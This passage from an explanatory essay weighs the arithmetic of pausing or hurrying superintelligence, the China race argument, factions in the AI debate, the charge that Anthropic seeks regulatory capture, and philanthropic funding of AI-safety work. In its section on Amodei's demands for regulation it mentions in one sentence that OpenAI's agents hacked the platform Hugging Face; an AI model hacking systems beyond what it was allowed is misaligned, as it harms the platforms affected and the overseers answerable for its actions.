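| All future people, on Bostrom's 2003 figures | Less than a billionth of potential lives | Less than 0.0000001 percentage points |

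The calculation depends on how much a year's delay would change the risk, which is not the same as how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% but thinks a pause would achieve nothing should oppose the pause, but someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a year of research would halve it should support one, even on the assumptions in the table's first row. So a person's estimate of the danger, which "doomer" is supposed to describe, doesn't by itself determine whether they should be a "decel".

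### Bostrom's case for hurrying, and a problem with it

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom returned to the question, this time counting only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

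The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching now with never launching, an outcome few people want. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The figure also relies heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

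Bostrom then considers when to launch superintelligence, which is much closer to what people argue about. In his model, waiting makes AI safer, but people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best waiting time under various assumptions. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once when the starting risk is 5%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait 9.4 years when it is 50%.

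Those waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years. The real figure is 0.76%, so his model makes the first year of waiting more than three times as deadly as it would be. His formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls (0.105 for a tenth a year), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. With 0.76% for m₀, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. That is a little too long, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age, but even a death rate of 1% gives more than eight years. A starting risk of 5% still means launching at once if safety improves by a tenth a year. If it improves by half each year, the best wait goes from about seven months to more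 than two years.

Bostrom does not present any of this as his final view. When a LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of acceleration, Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse this way of counting, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. In one posted version of the paper, he calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, while in the other he calls it "plausible".

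Effective altruists had reached similar results before. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Binder posted on their forum in 2021, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The result surprised Binder, who worried that selfish actors would accept even more risk.

So the two camps could use the same formula but disagree about the inputs. They dispute how many deaths AI would prevent, and how soon. Pausing the largest training runs for a year would not delay every medicine by a year, and Bostrom himself expects drugs developed with systems short of AGI to need long clinical trials. The camps also dispute how much safer a year's pause would make AI, and whether it might make AI more dangerous.

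They also dispute who counts. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that ends intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruins its potential. Anyone who expects machines to carry on happily without humans can therefore accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still not mind human extinction very much. So the paper may not persuade e/acc's founders to put safety first, even though they care about the distant future as much as any longtermist does.

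### Competition with China

The founders' principles of 2022 don't mention a race with China, and refer to the Chinese Communist Party only as an example of surveillance. The argument about a race comes mainly from the group that Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, calls the "tech right". This group wants the United States to dominate AI, and argues that regulation would slow American companies while China carried on. Some opponents of a slowdown have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who has become one of the industry's most prominent opponents, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies.

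This is a serious argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against countries stopping together. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He also expects that some countries would be tempted to cheat. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because governments will be able to see the danger in the systems they already have (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). This depends on progress being gradual. If AI improved very suddenly, there might be no such warning, and whoever was ahead would have more reason to keep going.

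The argument also assumes that the danger comes from who controls advanced AI. If nobody can control it, being first is no protection.

The United States could also keep a lead over China by holding China back, without speeding up its own work. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, wants to slow AI down and cut China off from American AI technology. Bostrom expects restrictions on chip exports to slow AI somewhat overall, so someone who takes competition with China very seriously could end up supporting a policy that decelerates AI.

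### People who don't fit on the line

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies in particular. Its supporters favour speed or caution depending on the technology. A supporter might want faster vaccine development and more secure software, but more caution about AI systems that help attackers or put a few people in charge of everyone else. Supporters share the accelerationists' distrust of central control and agree with AI safety researchers that some technologies are much more dangerous than others.

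It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Decentralisation can prevent one group from taking control, but it can also put dangerous tools in more hands.

One of Bostrom's results nevertheless supports being selective, because faster progress in medicine would be a reason to slow AI. If medicine made people live much longer without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be no deadlier than waiting less than ten years is now.

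Some people who fear AI also build it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI lab, and in September 2026 he and other AI chief executives called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio describes him as aligned with effective altruism. The blog post *Full speed ahead* says that Amodei and Bostrom have both recently argued for accelerationism. Its writer, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, finds that position "abhorrent". Either Amodei is a poor example of at least one camp, or the two camps are not really opposites.

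A company that fears AI can still have a coherent reason to build it. Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive compared with the others he considers, in which the leading developer stops and uses its lead to take precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends when rivals catch up. A cautious company can do this only if it is ahead, so it has a reason to race. But Bostrom estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for precautions. The reasoning also suits a company that earns money from AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was not persuaded. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

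People can also work on AI risk for years and still oppose most proposals for a pause. Bostrom has written about existential risk for more than two decades, and he now recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. He assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the real system, so a pause of a few months would be more useful then than now. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until such a system exists.

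Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, though he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one later. Companies might move the work to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. These are all worries about safety, and an accelerationist who doesn't believe in AI catastrophe has little reason to share most of them. Bostrom also says campaigns for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting money to safety research.

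### How opinions divide

*Why They Disagree* is the most systematic attempt to find where arguments about AI risk diverge. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract what guests said about AI's risks and effects in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately on each task, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and produced a final version. This yielded 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, with the premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

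Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk: 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as views that one person could not hold together, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% about human relationships. On whether AI might destroy humanity, then, something like a single line does separate optimists from pessimists.

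They then looked for each pair's root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement is typical. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

This is encouraging, because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts more easily than about values. It is also a little surprising, since counting future people lowers the bar for a delay by a factor of millions. Perhaps podcast guests rarely get to that question. Speakers left about two-fifths of their value premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, so the extraction seems reliable.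 However, one host chose all the guests, and his show leans towards science and technology. The researchers do cite an earlier project that had opposing experts argue for months and also traced their disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts.

The study compares arguments one topic at a time and doesn't show whether people who fear extinction also expect mass unemployment, or what they want governments to do. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that people's opinions on one question often don't predict their opinions on another. It examines a different divide, between people who worry mainly about present harms such as bias and people who worry mainly about losing control of future systems. An accelerationist might call both groups decels. The two groups disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they support many of the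 same regulations, and both think that companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. Other disagreements don't follow this divide, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly available models are dangerous. Bristow and colleagues wrote the paper to discourage polarisation, so they had a reason to look for common ground. Their list shows that mixed positions are possible, but not how common they are.

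Texas Public Radio's guide divides the debate into six factions:

| Faction | Main hope or worry |
|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | Faster AI will bring growth and better medicine; the tech right also wants American dominance |
| Populist right | Job losses, child safety, and the power of technology companies |
| Safetyists | Catastrophe or human extinction |
| Effective altruists | Existential risk and its effect on future generations |
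| AI ethics | Harms that AI already causes, including bias, surveillance and exploitation of workers |
| AI as a normal technology | Both the utopian and the dystopian stories about AI are wrong |

The guide's six factions are an improvement on two, but the boundaries between them are doubtful. According to the guide, effective altruists generally fund AI safety, while safetyists do the research and publicly call for regulation. Yet it lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he fits its definition of a safetyist because he co-founded a research institute and wants a global ban on advanced AI.

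The factions don't follow party lines either. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and both called for strict limits on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a national regulator and would rather cut China off.

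## The charge of regulatory capture

Accelerationists have an explanation for why companies that build advanced AI keep asking governments to regulate it: the companies expect to profit from the rules. Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Applied to AI, the charge runs like this:

1. A leading lab exaggerates the dangers of AI.
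2. Alarmed politicians impose costly rules, such as tests, audits or licences.
3. The lab can afford to comply, but its small rivals can't.
4. The rivals shrink or never start, and the lab gains their customers.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Rules could shut out small firms even if the danger is real and the lab is sincere about it, and a lab could exaggerate the danger for years without getting any rules passed.

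### Baptists and bootleggers

The theory behind the charge dates from 1983, when Bruce Yandle, an economist and the executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, tried to explain in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why companies sometimes want costly regulation. While reviewing proposed rules in an earlier government job, he had been surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His example was the laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because anyone who wants a drink on a Sunday has to buy it illegally. The two groups don't need to conspire, and the Baptists may be right about drink.

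Andreessen (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, four months before his manifesto. His Baptists are people who believe AI threatens humanity's existence ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, those banks grew much larger.

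Andreessen then blurs his own distinction when he adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". In Yandle's theory bootleggers profit because the law removes their competitors, but a university researcher gains nothing when a start-up closes. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs reports that the link Andreessen gives as evidence about universities led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

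Andreessen concedes that the Baptists may be right, and that attacking people's motives isn't enough to answer them. His firm, a16z, repeats the argument in *The Precautionary Empire* and extends it to the philanthropies that fund advocacy groups.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

Andreessen did not say which AI companies were the bootleggers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, named Anthropic on 14 October 2025, writing on X that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported the post for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

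He was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had just shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

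On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence and that there was "an agenda here". His charge therefore depends on how large the exaggeration is, which is hard to measure because people disagree about how large the risk is.

The claim about a state "frenzy" is easier to check. California's legislature passed more than a dozen AI bills in August 2024, including the AI safety bill SB 1047, according to Inside Global Tech. Others dealt with matters outside Anthropic's specialty, such as election deepfakes. State legislators had plenty of reasons of their own to regulate AI.

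In August 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, criticised a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He said Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Anthropic, quotes his spoken remarks. "I call it a DMV for AI," Sacks said, referring to the state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing, that China would win, and that the scheme would "become pure regulatory capture".

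These complaints are less consistent than he suggests. A queue that delays every frontier model also delays Anthropic's, and a company that leads by a few months has a lot to lose by waiting. The queue protects Anthropic only if it hurts rivals more. That could happen, because a company with large revenues can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up dependent on investors' money.

Amodei replied to similar criticism on X that month. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

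### Two California bills

If the charge is right, large labs should support regulation, and the regulation should burden small firms most. Two bills by California state senator Scott Wiener provide a test.

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2024 version, *SB 1047* (2024). The developer would then have had to assess the model's risks before using or releasing it and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. The committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime and would not impose exorbitant costs on start-ups. The bill's supporters said in Safe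 Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "little or no new duties".

Several provisions would have been strange for a dominant lab to want. Developers of the covered models had to publish a uniform price list for commercial access and could not discriminate unlawfully between customers. The state was to plan a public computing cluster. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so developers of the largest models faced the largest potential fines. A five-member board would oversee the new regulator, with one seat for the AI industry and another for the open-source community.

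The bill could still have hurt small firms indirectly. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies, such as Meta, let anyone download and modify. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for reasonable safeguards against dangerous modified versions. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models because of the legal risk, start-ups would have lost free access to them. The committee's reassurance that developers would only need to be able to shut down copies they control only partly answers this worry, because developers would also have had to guard against misuse.

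Large companies mostly did not behave as the charge implies. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also raised objections. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including dropping the proposed state regulator, a request that a company hoping to capture the regulator would be unlikely to make. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

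Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in part that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, leaving small developers alone, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. The heavier duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Developers above the computing threshold with less revenue publish a much simpler report. Both groups must report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the source for this account, lists Anthropic among the supporters, along with civil society, labour and AI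 safety groups.

| Company or group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Google and Meta | Raised objections | Not among the supporters the committee names |
| xAI | Its owner, Musk, supported it | Not among the supporters the committee names |
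| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

Anthropic's record fits the charge better than anyone else's, because it supported SB 53 while trade associations fought it. But SB 53 is poorly suited to shutting out small rivals. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so a competitor could reach almost 1% of that revenue before the heavier duties applied. Even a start-up that had raised billions from investors would escape them as long as it sold little. The revenue threshold helps newcomers but is arguably a gap in safety, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales.

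One weakness of SB 53's computing threshold is that more small developers will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have exempted them until they spent $100 million on a model. SB 53 has no such exemption and instead has a state department recommend updated definitions each year, which legislators may or may not adopt.

Industry pressure clearly influenced SB 53, mostly by weakening it. The committee says lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and letting companies withhold from the public their assessments of models they use internally. Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. If capture means that regulated firms get the rules they want, these concessions are better evidence of it than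 Anthropic's support for the bill, though they benefited both large and small companies.

### Can the charge be wrong?

Believers in the charge could answer that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 only because it wanted a federal law on better terms, and some evidence supports this. Speakers on an a16z podcast transcribed by StationLM recall that OpenAI's Sam Altman was testifying before Congress in the same period that Microsoft's Brad Smith was talking about licensing regimes for AI. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* notes with suspicion that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills.

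Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a super PAC with Andreessen and Ben Horowitz that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulated, which makes it difficult to see OpenAI as a simple case of the bootlegger. If supporting a bill is capture, and opposing it is a way of bargaining for capture later, then no position a company took could count against the theory. In the same essay that introduced his bootleggers, Andreessen complained that believers in AI catastrophe never explain "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He should answer the same question about his own hypothesis.

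The two sides also switch positions on whether companies should help write rules. Chalfant (2026) asked several people about this in Semafor's *Debatable*. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, said AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI has ties to Brockman and Andreessen's super PAC, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to keep builders at arm's length. Leamer's view is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Anthropic is too involved in policy.

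People were warning about AI long before AI companies had a market to protect, so Anthropic's business strategy can't explain where the fears came from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about such risks years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Amodei was writing about accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Andreessen himself mentions people who "claim to have been studying the topic for decades".

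The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* traces Amodei's demands for regulation to 2023, when Anthropic was already selling AI and he asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime". His demands grew much stronger in September 2026, when the company was about to sell shares to the public, but also two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Either the share sale or the hack could explain the timing, and a person may sincerely hold a belief for years and still press it harder when it becomes profitable.

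### Fixed costs and permission to train

The charge is most persuasive when it doesn't depend on motive. Compliance has fixed costs, so a rule can protect large companies even if everyone who supported it was honest. If audits and paperwork cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of sales for a company with revenues of $500 million but less than 0.01% for one with $65 billion. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument. It contrasts audits, which cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company, with product liability, which "scales with what a product does" because companies pay for the harm their products do.

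Thresholds are a good answer for most start-ups, which never come near $500 million in revenue or a $100 million training run. They are a weaker answer for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it must cross the threshold to do so. Even then, a compliance bill of this size would be a small part of its problems. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, describes how hard it already is for a handful of engineers to compete with Microsoft or Google, given the cost of data, computing and talent. An extra $5 million would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, which is a real burden but unlikely to decide who can enter the market.

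Thresholds also don't help rivals that are already large. According to Townhall, the company most exposed to new federal rules is Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025 and whose open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a strict safety test might block an open model that would pass if its maker kept control of it. The safety reason is genuine, but blocking such models would also benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Sacks called the FINRA proposal a "Trojan horse" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026) because standards that begin as voluntary could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage.

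Having to get a regulator's permission threatens competition more than paperwork does. A company can budget for an audit, but it can't sell a model that a regulator refuses to approve. Townhall points to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which it says never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Yandle, writing soon after Congress deregulated air travel, noted that some airline executives already wanted protection from unregulated prices. The comparison is imperfect because the Board controlled who could fly and what they charged, whereas a safety test needn't limit the number of AI companies. But an agency with the power to stop a model can use that power badly, and established firms have more money and time to influence its decisions.

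Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thinks this worry is overdone. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety, labour and liability rules that probably favour the big chains. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the restaurant market can absorb rules that a market with a handful of companies might not.

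The meat industry is a closer match because its large firms wanted the rules. According to Malone News, America's big meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because European countries had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns, and inspection reopened those markets. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for a broader system, and persuaded Congress to leave the cost with taxpayers. Malone News presents this as capture, and the packers' motives were commercial. But they gained partly because inspection addressed buyers' real concern about hygiene, which shows that a rule can serve both the public and the largest companies.

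In September 2026 Amodei proposed something much closer to a licence than SB 53. He wanted leading labs to slow down together while outside evaluators monitored them, and wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the talks. Competitors who agree to restrict output risk breaking antitrust law, which is why opponents call the plan a cartel. Sacks replied on 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI already led the field and could slow down whenever they liked. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He also disputed the independence of METR, one of the proposed evaluators, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

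Sacks is right that a sincere company can start by restraining itself, and Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. His argument is less convincing for longer pauses. If open models are only four months behind, as Townhall says, two companies that stopped for a year would lose the lead, and someone else would build the models they feared. Safety would then require binding their competitors too. A cartel would also want its competitors bound, so a request to bind them can't by itself show whether a company is sincere.

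On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, says that government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. SB 53 gives the state no such power. The argument about permission therefore applies fully to these proposals, while the older argument about fixed costs applies weakly to a law that requires companies to publish documents. How much the proposals would protect incumbents depends on details such as who appoints the testers, how quickly they must decide, and whether a company can appeal a refusal.

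Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists with commercial interests of their own. Yandle observed that "regulation is relief for some and a burden for others", and the same is true of deregulation. Accelerationists who sincerely believe that speed saves lives can be its Baptists, with investors as their bootleggers. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. This would spare companies that train models, but it could put more responsibility on the businesses that use them. Many of those businesses are small and would have had no new duties under SB 1047.

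Relying on liability also tilts the market, though towards companies too small to pay for the harm they might cause rather than the large companies that fixed compliance costs favor. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't pay for a disaster that does $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit over a disaster that large restrains it much less than it restrains Google.

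## The charge of a funded network

David Sacks says Americans distrust AI because a few rich effective altruists paid for a campaign to frighten them. He calls the organisations they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex". His accusation is related to that of regulatory capture, but it targets philanthropists rather than companies.

In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune on Sacks's charge that money from a funded network had changed minds about AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and she calls the movement "top down". As evidence of the money's effect,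 Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Nobody disputes that the donors exist and have spent a lot. Whether the people they fund act together and whether those people believe what they say are separate questions. The polling bears only on whether the public would be relaxed about AI without them, and it's weak evidence even for that, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how far the government controls the press. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses "rather than existential risk". If donors paid to spread fear of extinction but the public came to fear for its jobs, the donors probably weren't the main cause of that fear.

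Sacks keeps returning to the theme. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a hostile commentary on his podcast, criticizes his talk of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he used the newer phrase in September 2026. He remained an investor while advising the White House, an arrangement that a passage quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025) calls "one of the most advantageous moonlighting roles in the federal government".

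### How much the donors have given

Estimates of the total depend heavily on what people count. The Bull Moose Project, a political group, put out a much larger figure than Weiss-Blatt's. It said a network of donors around Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's presentation of these numbers deceptive. The numbers cover the donors' spending as a whole, and Coefficient Giving has funded plenty besides AI safety. The same report says $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations combined. That is well below Weiss-Blatt's billion for AI risk alone, so the two counts can't be measuring the same thing.

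The figures for individual grants are firmer. The table lists some of the larger grants from Open Philanthropy. Most of the figures come from Politico's reporting. The figure for Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI, comes from a database of public grant records, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Research on technology and security |
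| OpenAI | $30 million, 2017 | AI safety work |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $23.1 million by October 2026 | Journalism fellowships and grants |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million, 2023 | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, 2022 | General work on AI risk |
| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million, 2022 | Policy fellows' salaries |

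These grants come to about $174 million, though some of that paid for work on other subjects. Manifund is itself part of the network. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes it as an EA fundraising body and argues from the left that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

Open Philanthropy's staff have been open about their interest in policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips, and he contrasted this work with "splashy public communications". His remark supports the claim that the network has influenced policy, but it gives some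 reason to doubt that the network mainly produced mass propaganda.

The sums may soon grow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that newly rich AI employees will give through a few organisations aligned with EA, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

### Fellows in Washington and in newsrooms

Politico made a version of the charge two years before Sacks named the "complex". *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Three senators who led on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or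 biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellows.

Documents support much of this account. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. So the funder looked for people interested in catastrophic risks without requiring them to share its conclusions,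 which is still more selection than Zwetsloot's answer suggested.

It is harder to tell what the fellows changed. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said theirs had worked largely on semiconductor legislation, but offices have reason to play down a fellow's influence. The ethics experts Bordelon interviewed had objections that didn't depend on proof of influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders have policy interests. That rule seems sensible whoever the funder is.

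The most awkward document was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND its $5.5 million grant, Alstott sent members of another philanthropic network a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said that the proposal wasn't final and that funders could not influence its analysis. The email shows that a well-connected researcher was quietly trying to change the law, but not that his funder asked him to. People close to the funder also disagreed about licensing. Two months later Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company Moskovitz had backed, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

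Some critics quoted by Politico objected that lawmakers will hear more about extinction and less about bias or privacy if one philanthropist pays for many of the experts available when Congress turns to AI. That objection holds even if every fellow was sincere and nobody gave any orders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought the timing mattered because Congress would pay attention to AI only once. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico report, described "an avalanche of tech dollars" behind warnings of an AI apocalypse.

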